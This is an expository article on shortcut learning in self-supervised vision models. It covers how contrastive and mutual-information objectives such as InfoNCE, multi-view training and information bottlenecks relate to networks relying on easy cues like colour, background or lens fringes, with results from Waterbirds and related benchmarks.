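# Shortcut learning in self-supervised representation learning, and whether multi-view contrastive or mutual-information objectives reduce it

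## Shortcut features, self-supervised training and mutual information

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a signal other than the intended one. This is usually an easy signal, such as the grass behind a cow, a hospital's metal token on a chest X-ray, or an object's colour instead of its shape. The model scores well on new data that resemble the training data, but fails when the easy signal no longer appears with the intended content.

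In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task whose answers come from the data themselves, without human labels. This training produces an encoder, a network that turns each input into a vector (its representation), and people later use these vectors for tasks that were not planned for during training. Many of these methods train the encoder to give similar vectors to two views of one item, such as two crops of a photograph, or a photograph and its caption. Researchers often describe the aim as maximising the mutual information between the views. They disagree about whether such training reduces shortcuts. Some argue that agreement between views filters out features found in only one of them. Others argue that the encoder learns only the easiest signal the views share, or that the choice of views and data determines the outcome whatever the objective.

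### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ from it systematically. A shortcut feature is one that such a rule relies on. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to random guessing when the layout changes, because it learned to classify by location. Shape would have worked just as well in training, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape,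 but nothing in the pictures marks shape as the right answer.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning probabilistically. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. A model takes a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part. Under this definition, a feature is a shortcut only relative to a particular deployment. Grass, for example, would be a reliable cue for cows if every cow stood on grass. The definition is narrower than the one Geirhos and colleagues use. In their star and moon pictures, shape alone determines the label, so location adds no information even in training and would not count as spurious, yet the network relied on it. When several features are each sufficient to predict the label,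 one cannot tell from the data why a network uses a particular one, and has to examine the network.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the easiest of several features that predict the answer. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured it with synthetic images that each combine a shape, a texture and a colour. They trained image classifiers on sets in which two of these attributes always went together, so either one predicted the label. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could read each attribute off the network's internal activations. One attribute was always much more readable than the other. When colour and shape were redundant, colour was almost perfectly readable and shape considerably less so, in some layers less than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was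 more readable. The same test gave the same order in untrained networks, so in these experiments a feature's ease can be measured by how readable it is before training.

A network can also prefer an easily extracted feature to one that predicts the label more reliably. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 bits. Half of each string carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried one that requires an exclusive-or computation, which a linear layer cannot perform. The network preferred the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the hard feature. Both experiments used supervised networks and artificial data, and the second used a five-layer network with 256 training examples. The result therefore shows that this preference can occur, but gives little evidence of how often it occurs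 with natural data.

### Contrastive training and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning replaces labels with a matching task. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely used system that trains on batches of unlabelled photographs. SimCLR creates two views of each photograph using random augmentations, such as a crop resized to full size, a colour distortion and a blur. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and views of different photographs form negative pairs. An encoder maps each view to a representation, a small network called the projection head maps the representation to another vector, and the loss compares these final vectors. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's representations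 reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, matching a standard supervised network.

The loss goes by the name InfoNCE. For one view $x$, the anchor, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s_1^-/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{N-1}^-/\tau}}$$

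Here $s^+$ is the anchor's similarity to its true partner, and $s_1^-$ to $s_{N-1}^-$ are its similarities to the negatives, making $N$ candidates in total. Each similarity is the dot product of the trained network's output vectors for the pair, which have length one, so it lies between −1 and 1. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true partner, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many anchors in training. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability.

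Take an anchor with three candidates, whose similarities to it are 0.8 for the partner and 0.5 and 0.1 for the two negatives:

| | Similarity $s$ | $e^{s/\tau}$ at $\tau=0.5$ | $e^{s/\tau}$ at $\tau=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | 0.8 | 4.95 | 2,981 |
| Closer negative | 0.5 | 2.72 | 148 |
| Farther negative | 0.1 | 1.22 | 2.72 |
| Sum | | 8.89 | 3,132 |
| Probability of the partner | | 0.557 | 0.952 |
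| Loss (natural log) | | 0.585 | 0.049 |

An encoder that gave all three candidates the same similarity would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10. Lowering the temperature reduces the loss here because the partner already has the highest similarity. It also increases the closer negative's share of the negatives' combined weight, from 69% at a temperature of 0.5 to 98% at 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the candidates that are hardest to tell from the partner.

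The formula does not account for where a similarity comes from. If the photographs show dogs, a similarity of 0.8 gives the same loss whether it comes from a shared tint or from the encoder recognising the dog.

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced the name InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their system learned, among other things, to pick out upcoming stretches of speech from a set of candidates. Their loss had no temperature and scored each pair using a learned matrix. Chen and colleagues called their own version NT-Xent, but recent papers mostly call it InfoNCE too, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out.

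### Mutual information and the log N ceiling

The "Info" refers to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables $x$ and $c$ it is

$$I(x;c) = \sum_{x}\sum_{c} p(x,c)\,\log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. It is zero when the variables are independent. Suppose two views of an object share its colour, one of eight equally common colours, and its shape, one of eight equally common shapes that occur independently of colour, and nothing else. Specifying both attributes takes 6 bits, and seeing one view removes all 6 bits of uncertainty about them in the other, so the mutual information is 6 bits. An encoder that kept colour and dropped shape would retain only 3. This is much of the appeal of mutual information as a remedy for shortcuts: on paper, maximising it leaves no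 room for dropping the shape (there are doubts about how far that carries over to practice).

Nobody can compute the quantity directly for photographs, since that would require the probability distribution of photographs. Van den Oord and colleagues offered a lower bound that needs only samples:

$$I(x;c) \ge \log N - \mathcal{L}_N$$

where $\mathcal{L}_N$ is the average InfoNCE loss with $N$ candidates. The reasoning is roughly this. Before anyone looks at the anchor, each of the $N$ candidates is equally likely to be the partner, an uncertainty of log $N$. The loss measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is what the anchor revealed, and an anchor cannot reveal more about its partner than the mutual information between them. The 2018 derivation relied on an approximation; Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved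 the bound without it.

The loss cannot fall below zero, so the estimate on the right cannot exceed log $N$, however much information the views share. SimCLR's largest batch has 8,192 photographs, which gives each anchor one partner and 16,382 negatives, so $N$ is 16,383 and the limit is 14 bits. Van den Oord and colleagues say that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label with 1,024 categories contains 10. If two crops of a photograph share more than 14 bits, which seems likely, an encoder can bring the loss close to zero while leaving out much of what they share.

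The estimate can also fall well short of the true value when that value is within the ceiling. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) give an example where the true value is 2 bits. With four candidates, log $N$ is also 2 bits, but the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed about 1.19 bits. With 64 candidates, it reaches at most 1.93 bits. They conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Switching to another lower bound does not remove the ceiling, because *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

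### Linear probes and worst-group accuracy

A low loss therefore doesn't show what a representation contains. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's representations to predict some attribute and then scored on new data. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term for studying a network's layers one by one. High accuracy shows that the attribute is present in an accessible form, but low accuracy is harder to interpret because the attribute may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use. When van den Oord and colleagues probed their speech representations for phones, the individual sounds of speech, a linear classifier got 64.6% right and a classifier with one hidden layer got 72.5%, so the representations contained information about phones that the linear classifier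 couldn't use.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, evaluate a model's predictions by worst-group accuracy. They divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected shortcut, and report the accuracy on the group where it is lowest. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. When they stopped ordinary training early, the average fell only to 93.8% while the worst group fell to 6.7%, so the average barely reflected the failure. Worst-group accuracy can only be measured if someone already suspects the shortcut and has labelled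 it in the data.

### Suppressed features and ignored ones

A classifier may mislabel a waterbird in a forest for either of two reasons. In feature suppression, the representation contains no usable information about the bird, because the background was enough to satisfy the training objective. In spurious reliance, the representation encodes the bird well, but the classifier gives more weight to the trees. Worst-group accuracy is low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

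Under Robinson and colleagues' strict definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its output vectors stays the same whatever value the feature takes. In experiments, suppression is more a matter of degree. Hermann and Lampinen found that image attributes the network did not use often remained partly readable. Their bit-string experiment, however, seems to show genuine suppression, because the hard feature was reliably readable only when the network was using it, and decoders more powerful than a linear probe did little better.

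Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give the best evidence for the other explanation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the same birds were shown on a plain grey background. The network had evidently learned what the birds look like, but the background often outweighed this in its predictions. So Kirichenko and colleagues kept the encoder of a network trained on the standard dataset and replaced its final layer with one trained on a small set in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy dropped from 98.1% to 94.2%.

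Their networks had started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which may be where the knowledge of birds came from. A further test used networks without this pretraining. Each image had an easy digit in its top half and something harder in its bottom half. When the two always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. If the bottom half showed harder digits or clothing, a new classifier could still recover it well from the representation. In the hardest version, which used cars and trucks, recovery was good only if the digit was sometimes wrong in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result. In a two-layer network, an easy linear feature competes with an exclusive-or signal and eventually suppresses it, and the easy feature inevitably dominates when its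 correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Contrastive training can easily meet that condition, because a tint or watermark that the augmentations leave intact is present in both views of every positive pair.

Fixing one fault need not fix the other. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for the background and one for the bird. A classifier that weights the background heavily has the second fault, and refitting its weights on balanced data repairs it. If the encoder discards the bird number, however, no choice of weights does better than chance on balanced data, because the background predicts nothing there and the classifier has no other information. The repair then has to happen in the encoder, through its objective, its views or its data. But an encoder that recovers the bird number does not prevent the second fault. A classifier fitted to skewed labels can still rely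 on the background, as the 38.4% network did even though its features captured the birds well. Refitting on balanced data is also an imperfect repair. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested it on data that included medical images and found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

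How to interpret a probe's score therefore depends on the probe's training data. A probe trained on balanced groups tests whether the useful feature is available in the representation. If the feature and the shortcut nearly always coincide in the training data, the probe can rely on the shortcut. A poor worst-group result could then mean either that the representation suppresses the useful feature or that the probe relies on the shortcut instead.

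## How shortcuts appear when a model is trained without labels

Shortcuts can enter label-free training in two ways. The training task may have an easy answer, as when an encoder can match two crops of a photograph by their tint. Or an easy signal in the data may correlate with something people will later want to predict, as when waterbirds nearly always appear against water backgrounds. Researchers have dealt with many of the easy answers by changing the augmentations. Correlations in the data are harder to address because the usual augmentations leave them in place.

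### Patch placement and lens fringes

Before contrastive learning became common, self-supervised vision relied on puzzles known as pretext tasks. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two patches from a photograph, the second from one of the eight positions around the first, and trained a network to predict that position. They reasoned that a network would have to recognise objects and their parts to do this well.

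"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" trains a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same image. A line or texture that runs from one patch into the next can reveal the answer, so the training setup leaves a gap of about half a patch between them and shifts each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels. The network still found another shortcut. Some patches with similar representations came from the same part of the frame regardless of what they showed, because the network was using chromatic aberration. A lens bends each colour slightly differently, and in some cameras the green channel comes out a little smaller than the red and blue ones. The resulting colour fringes reveal where in the frame each patch came from, which is enough to work out their relative position.

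To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best tenth makes the network look more accurate than it is, so the rise in error to 0.321 after they shifted green and magenta towards grey is stronger evidence. Their other fix was to replace two of the three colour channels, chosen at random for each patch, with noise. Starting from an encoder trained with either fix, an object detector scored about 46 on a standard benchmark, compared with 39.8 when trained from scratch. Both encoders used a fix, so these scores don't show how much damage the fringes did. Other researchers added their own fixes, such as the chroma blurring in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017).

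### Matching crops by colour

Doersch and colleagues had also considered training a network to detect images in which one patch came from a different photograph. They rejected the idea because the network could find the answer from colour and lighting. Contrastive learning resembles this task, since the encoder has to distinguish crops of one photograph from crops of others.

In their work on SimCLR, Chen and colleagues plotted the pixel intensities of several crops and found that crops of one photograph had similar histograms, distinct enough from those of another photograph to tell the two apart. They conjectured that networks exploit this similarity, so they combined cropping with random colour distortion. With any single augmentation, the network could match views of the same photograph almost perfectly and still learn poor representations. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised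 Contrastive Learning* (2025) quotes SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy in this experiment as 56.3% with both augmentations and 18.8% with colour distortion alone. With colour distortion alone, both views showed the same region, so the encoder could presumably match them by layout.

Increasing the colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. Colour distortion therefore seems to help SimCLR by making the matching task harder to solve through shortcuts, a safeguard that a network trained on labels does not need.

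The clearest measurement of the effect comes from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced a method called BYOL and compared it with a reproduction of SimCLR. The figures are ImageNet accuracies of a linear probe:

| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Without colour distortion | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Random crops only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

BYOL uses no negative pairs. It trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for the other view. The paper's explanation for the difference is that contrastive training does little to make an encoder keep anything beyond colour once colour is enough to identify the matching view, whereas BYOL's network has to predict whatever its copy's output contains. The results fit this explanation, though BYOL also lost 13 points when crops were the only augmentation left.

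Some shortcuts come from the training setup rather than the images. SimCLR's encoder contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages over the images that a processor handles together. Both views of an image go to the same processor, so those averages leak information about which views belong together. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages across all processors.

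### The adversarial lens

Each of these fixes depended on a person noticing the cue. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tried to automate the search. They put a small image-editing network, the "lens", in front of the encoder and trained the two against each other. The encoder minimises the loss of the training task, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, on the edited pictures, while the lens $L$ minimises

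$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - L(x_i) \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards edits that make the task harder, and the second penalises changes to the pixels. A large $\lambda$ restricts the lens to small edits, so it targets whichever cue helps the encoder most relative to the pixel changes needed to disrupt it.

The first test used a planted shortcut. The training task was to tell whether a small picture was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a small arrow in one corner of each picture revealed the answer. A linear probe that sorted the pictures into ten object classes then scored 17.8%, compared with 81.8% when the encoder was trained on pictures without arrows. With the lens, it scored 76.8%. The gains on ImageNet were much smaller, between 1.8 and 3.7 percentage points across four training tasks, and these are the best results from five values of $\lambda$.

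The lens edited images differently for each task. For patch placement, it mostly altered colour fringes at sharp edges, as expected from the 2015 work. For a task of matching altered copies of an image, it changed the colour of the whole image. For rotation, it hid watermarks, but also the eyes and noses of dogs, which a later task might well need. Minderer and colleagues therefore gave the probe two representations of each image, one made with the lens and one without.

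When applied to SimCLR, the lens reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, much as SimCLR's own augmentations do. This supports the colour conjecture, since the lens was not given specific features to target. The overlap with the augmentations also left the lens with little to add. ImageNet accuracy fell below the usual 68.9% at every setting tested, although the average score on 19 other tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5.

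These episodes are now mostly of historical interest. Patch placement and rotation gave way to methods that compare whole views, and later to masked autoencoders, which hide parts of an image and learn to fill them in. Hand-designed crops, colour distortion and blur became standard for the methods that compare views. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) applied the lens idea to supervised classifiers. Camera traces, however, are still a problem in current encoders, as a later section describes.

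### Waterbirds without labels

Colour distortion does little to stop a model from matching crops by their background. Two crops from a photo of a duck on a lake will usually both show water, and the water is still recognisable after recolouring. Matching by background solves the training task, and it becomes a shortcut only when the model is later used to identify the kind of bird.

Researchers can measure shortcut learning with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto mostly matching backgrounds. In the self-supervised version, an encoder trains on the images alone, and a linear classifier then learns to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using the frozen representations. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimCLR reached 76.2% accuracy on average but only 19.2% in its worst group. A masked autoencoder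 did about as badly, with 74.9% and 17.6%, so the failure is not limited to contrastive training.

Guessing would give about 50%, so 19.2% means that the classifier relied on a misleading cue, almost certainly the background. This is spurious reliance, whether or not the encoder also suppressed the bird features. Qiang and colleagues do not mention balancing the classifier's training data. They also give no result for a supervised network, so we cannot tell from their numbers whether labels would have helped. Their remedy, which changes how pictures are grouped into batches, raised SimCLR's worst-group accuracy to 24.9%, still far below guessing.

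Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, did balance the classifier's training data, so that the background no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy was 43.8% for SimCLR and 48.3% for SimSiam, which uses only positive pairs. The two studies used different implementations, so the gap between 19.2% and 43.8% doesn't isolate the effect of balancing. But worst-group accuracy this close to guessing, even after balancing, suggests that the encoders had captured little about the birds.

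Hamidieh and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of groups using SimSiam's representations. The error was 44.9%, not much better than guessing, when only the type of bird differed, but 9.4% when only the background differed. This looks much more like feature suppression than like a good representation with a bad classifier on top. However, the encoders had started from random weights, and Waterbirds is a very small dataset from which to learn about birds.

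### Why the rare combinations fare worst

Hamidieh and colleagues trace the problem to the augmentations. A crop can easily remove the part of a bird that identifies it, but it usually keeps the background. An augmented image of a waterbird on land may then be hard to distinguish from one of a landbird on land. Contrastive training pulls together the representations of views that could have come from the same image, so it tends to pull these two groups together.

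They estimated how often this happens by training classifiers to tell two groups apart and counting their errors on augmented pictures. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups that shared a background but not a type of bird, 11.2% for groups that shared a type of bird but not a background, and 7.8% for groups that shared neither. The first error was also higher than the second on the three other datasets they measured. The gap was large for celebrity faces (10.4% against 3.7%) and small for MetaShift, a collection of animal photographs (16.3% against 13.6%). The few waterbirds on land are therefore most easily confused with the thousands of landbirds on land.

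They also analysed a simplified case with four equally common groups. Let $\rho$ be the weight of the link between pictures in the same group, $s$ between pictures that share only the background, $v$ between pictures that share only the type of bird, and $d$ between pictures that share neither. For a version of the contrastive loss that can be solved exactly, the sizes of the two features in the representation are

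$$\text{background: } \sqrt{\rho + s - v - d} \qquad \text{bird: } \sqrt{\rho + v - s - d}$$

The background feature is larger whenever $s$ exceeds $v$. With illustrative weights of 0.56, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.08, the background feature has size 0.79 and the bird feature 0.58. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier can rely on the background even if every combination is equally common during pretraining. But the bird feature is still present in this model, so a classifier fitted to balanced labels could use it. The bird feature is suppressed outright only if the model also limits what the encoder can hold. An encoder with room for only one of the two features would keep the background.

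If the augmentations are the cause, balancing the groups before pretraining should not help much. Hamidieh and colleagues tried three balancing methods on five datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +3.0 percentage points. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a planted shortcut, it fell by 8 to 19 points. One of the methods shrinks every group to the size of the smallest, which would leave 224 images in the standard Waterbirds training set, yet the result was half a point better than with the full set. This is consistent with their explanation, but also with the encoder having learned almost nothing about birds in either case.

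One remedy changes the positive pairs inside the network instead of in the image. One view passes through the normal encoder and the other through a copy with the smallest weights in its later layers set to zero. The idea is that those layers hold the easy features, so matching the two outputs should push the encoder to learn other features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.8% to 55.4% for SimCLR on Waterbirds, and from 42.3% to 79.6% for SimSiam on MetaShift.

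A more direct option is to pair images of the same bird on different backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does this with generated images, then adds supervised training that focuses on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% without the contrastive stage. The contrastive stage therefore added 2.9 points, while the generated images and the group-aware training with labels produced most of the result.

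### Whether dropping the labels helps by itself

Supervised training also produces models that rely on backgrounds, so none of this shows that label-free training is worse. There is a reasonable argument that it should be better. If two features both predict the label perfectly, a supervised network can stop after learning one of them. A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels, so it has to represent the picture more fully.

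The first broad comparison gave this argument little support. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) tested eight contrastive models and 24 supervised ones, all trained on ImageNet. One test used pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Most of the contrastive models classified these pictures mainly by texture, as supervised models do. The contrastive and supervised models also made mistakes on the same pictures, with as much overlap between the two kinds as within each kind.

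SimCLR was a partial exception. It relied on texture in 58% to 61% of its decisions, no more than the supervised network Inception-V3, and was more robust to some kinds of image noise. Geirhos and colleagues could not say whether its objective or its augmentations explained these results. The finding may not be stable, since Minderer and colleagues found that their SimCLR network relied on shape in only 29% of cases.

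However, the contrastive models' predictions in this comparison came from classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. Texture and shape nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so the preference for texture may lie in the classifier rather than the encoder.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separated the two. Each of their pictures joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane. They trained encoders with three self-supervised methods, four kinds of autoencoder (networks that compress a picture and reconstruct it) and ordinary supervision, using the same augmentations throughout. They then fitted a linear classifier to each frozen encoder, either on the original pictures or on new ones in which digits and photographs were paired at random. The table gives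 accuracy at telling cars from planes on randomly paired test pictures. The last column is calculated from the differences they report.

| Encoder training | Classifier fitted on random pairs | Classifier fitted on original pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-supervised (average) | 86.1% | 51.3% |
| Autoencoder (average) | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 50.7% |

The supervised encoder kept almost no usable information about the photographs, while the self-supervised encoders kept a good deal. This is the best evidence that dropping labels can prevent suppression. But the advantage disappears in the last column, where a classifier fitted to labels that carry the same shortcut does no better than guessing, however the encoder was trained. This may also explain why Geirhos and colleagues, who measured predictions, saw so little difference.

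Shi and colleagues found the same ordering on tissue slides and satellite images when they selected training data in which an image's place of origin perfectly predicted its label. On the datasets used by Hamidieh and colleagues, however, standard self-supervised encoders generally did worse than supervised ones. One likely reason is that the shortcut in a dataset like Waterbirds is imperfect. Because a few waterbirds appear on land, a supervised network can reduce its training error by learning about the birds themselves, while a self-supervised encoder has no labels to learn this from. When the shortcut is perfect, a supervised network can fit every training label using the shortcut alone. Similarly, the supervised networks of Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the hardest features well only if the easy digit sometimes didn't match the label.

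More recent evidence is limited. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested ImageNet models on pictures that vary an object's size, position and background. A model pretrained as a masked autoencoder showed the same pattern of failures as the others, and had the lowest accuracy of all the architectures in one set of conditions. Because it also differed from the others in ways besides pretraining, the result shows only that label-free pretraining did not prevent these failures in this model.

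## The case that agreement between views removes shortcuts

Most of the shortcuts in the previous section, such as tint and background, were features that both views contain. The case for multi-view training starts from views that share little except their content. If a caption never mentions the watermark on a photograph, representing the watermark doesn't help an encoder match the photograph to the caption. Several groups have proved versions of this claim, but it is still unclear how often real data meet the proofs' assumptions and whether training reaches the solutions they describe.

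### The multi-view assumption

The argument rests on the multi-view assumption: what a later task needs is in both views, and what it does not need is in one view at most. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, write the first half as

$$I(X;T \mid S) \le \varepsilon$$

where $X$ is one view, $S$ is the other and $T$ is what the task requires. The left side is a conditional mutual information, the amount that $X$ reveals about $T$ to someone who already knows $S$. For a photograph with the caption "a dog in a park", it is close to zero if the task is to tell dogs from cats, and large if the task is to name the breed. Tsai and colleagues consider the inequality mild for ordinary augmentations, which change an image's style but not its content. It fails if an augmentation adds so much noise that it hides the object.

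Deep InfoMax (Hjelm and colleagues, *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, 2018) predates the idea that agreement between views removes shortcuts. It maximises the mutual information between an image and its own representation, so encoding a watermark raises the objective as much as encoding any other feature with the same information content. *Contrastive Multiview Coding* (Tian, Krishnan and Isola, 2019) instead maximises the mutual information between views. One of its pairings splits an image into lightness and colour channels, so encoding a feature visible only in the colour channels does not raise the objective. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty on any information in one view's representation that is absent from the other view.

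### Sufficient and minimal sufficient representations

Call the views $v_1$ and $v_2$, and let $z_1$ be the representation of $v_1$. It is sufficient for $v_2$ if $I(v_1;v_2 \mid z_1)=0$, which means that the original view reveals nothing about the partner beyond what the representation already reveals. It is minimal sufficient if, among all sufficient representations, it holds the least information about $v_1$. Federici and colleagues split that information in two:

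$$I(v_1;z_1) = \underbrace{I(v_1;z_1 \mid v_2)}_{\text{only in } v_1} + \underbrace{I(v_2;z_1)}_{\text{also in } v_2}$$

Suppose a photograph shows one of eight equally common shapes and carries one of sixteen equally common watermarks, and its caption names only the shape. A representation that keeps both the shape and the watermark holds 7 bits and is sufficient for predicting the caption. One that keeps only the shape is also sufficient and holds 3 bits, the fewest a sufficient representation can hold.

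It takes only a few steps to show that the watermark cannot help with matching. Divide $v_1$ into a part $c$ that is related to the other view and a part $n$ that reveals nothing about the other view once $c$ is known. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, analyse a version of contrastive training in which a network judges whether a pair is real or made up. The best possible score for a pair is the logarithm of

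$$\frac{p(v_1,v_2)}{p(v_1)\,p(v_2)} = \frac{p(v_2 \mid c,n)}{p(v_2)} = \frac{p(v_2 \mid c)}{p(v_2)}$$

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because $n$ adds no information to $c$. The watermark no longer appears in the expression, so two photographs that differ only in their watermarks should get the same score with every caption. InfoNCE has the same optimum, apart from a term that is the same for all of an anchor's candidates and so doesn't affect the choice among them.

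The encoder must also keep what the task needs. For a label $y$, Federici and colleagues prove that

$$I(y;z_1) \ge I(y;v_1v_2) - I(v_1;v_2 \mid z_1) - I(v_1;y \mid v_2) - I(v_2;y \mid v_1)$$

The right-hand side is all the information the two views together contain about the label, minus three possible losses: shared information that the encoder missed, label information found only in $v_1$, and label information found only in $v_2$. Sufficiency makes the first loss zero, and the multi-view assumption makes the other two zero. The representation is then as informative about the label as both views together, even though training used no labels.

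### Useless for matching, but not necessarily dropped

A representation that keeps the watermark is still sufficient, and maximising mutual information does not penalise it. Federici and colleagues raise this objection to earlier multi-view methods. An encoder could store the watermark in a direction that the similarity score ignores, and a classifier trained later could still use it.

Their remedy makes each encoder output a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector, and trains with the loss

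$$-I(z_1;z_2) + \beta\, D_{\text{SKL}}$$

where $D_{\text{SKL}}$ measures how far apart the distributions for the two views are and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A watermark that moves one distribution but not the other increases the penalty. They tested the loss on handwritten digits, making two views of each digit by shifting, rotating and stretching it slightly and corrupting a fifth of its pixels. The table gives the results when InfoNCE estimates the mutual information. Identifying the digit takes about 2.3 nats.

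| Training objective | Information kept about the image | Accuracy with 10 labels | Accuracy with 60,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information between image and representation | 12.8 nats | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Information between views | 12.2 nats | 50.2% | 96.5% |
| Information between views, with penalty | 4.6 nats | 81.8% | 97.8% |

Adding a second view greatly improved accuracy but removed hardly any information. The penalty accounted for most of the removal, and with a different estimator it reduced the total to 2.4 nats and raised accuracy with ten labels to 97.1%. These mutual information estimates are rough. The distortions were also unrelated to the digit, so the experiment measures how well the method discards noise and how few labels a classifier then needs. A shortcut that predicts the label would be a harder test.

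Discarding information can reduce accuracy if the assumption holds only roughly. Federici and colleagues also trained on Flickr photographs, using the tags people had attached as the second view. One picture's tags mention colours and a building, while its labels include clouds and sky. A strong penalty helped considerably when labels were scarce but slightly reduced accuracy when all of them were available, presumably because it removed information about things like the clouds. They also prove that for any representation that discards some information, there is a task that needs exactly what it discarded.

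### Guarantees for later tasks

Tsai and colleagues put keeping and discarding into one framework. If a representation $Z$ of $X$ captures as much as possible about the other view, then

$$I(X;T) - \varepsilon \;\le\; I(Z;T) \;\le\; I(X;T)$$

so it loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the information the task needs. For the information that the task does not need, they prove

$$I(Z;X \mid T) = I(X;S \mid T) + I(Z;X \mid S,T)$$

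The last term is the watermark's contribution, and a minimal representation reduces it to zero. The term $I(X;S \mid T)$ is information that both views contain but the task doesn't need. Compression can't remove it without also reducing the agreement between views. A background that appears in both crops is information of this kind, so the theorem implies that ideal contrastive training would keep the background.

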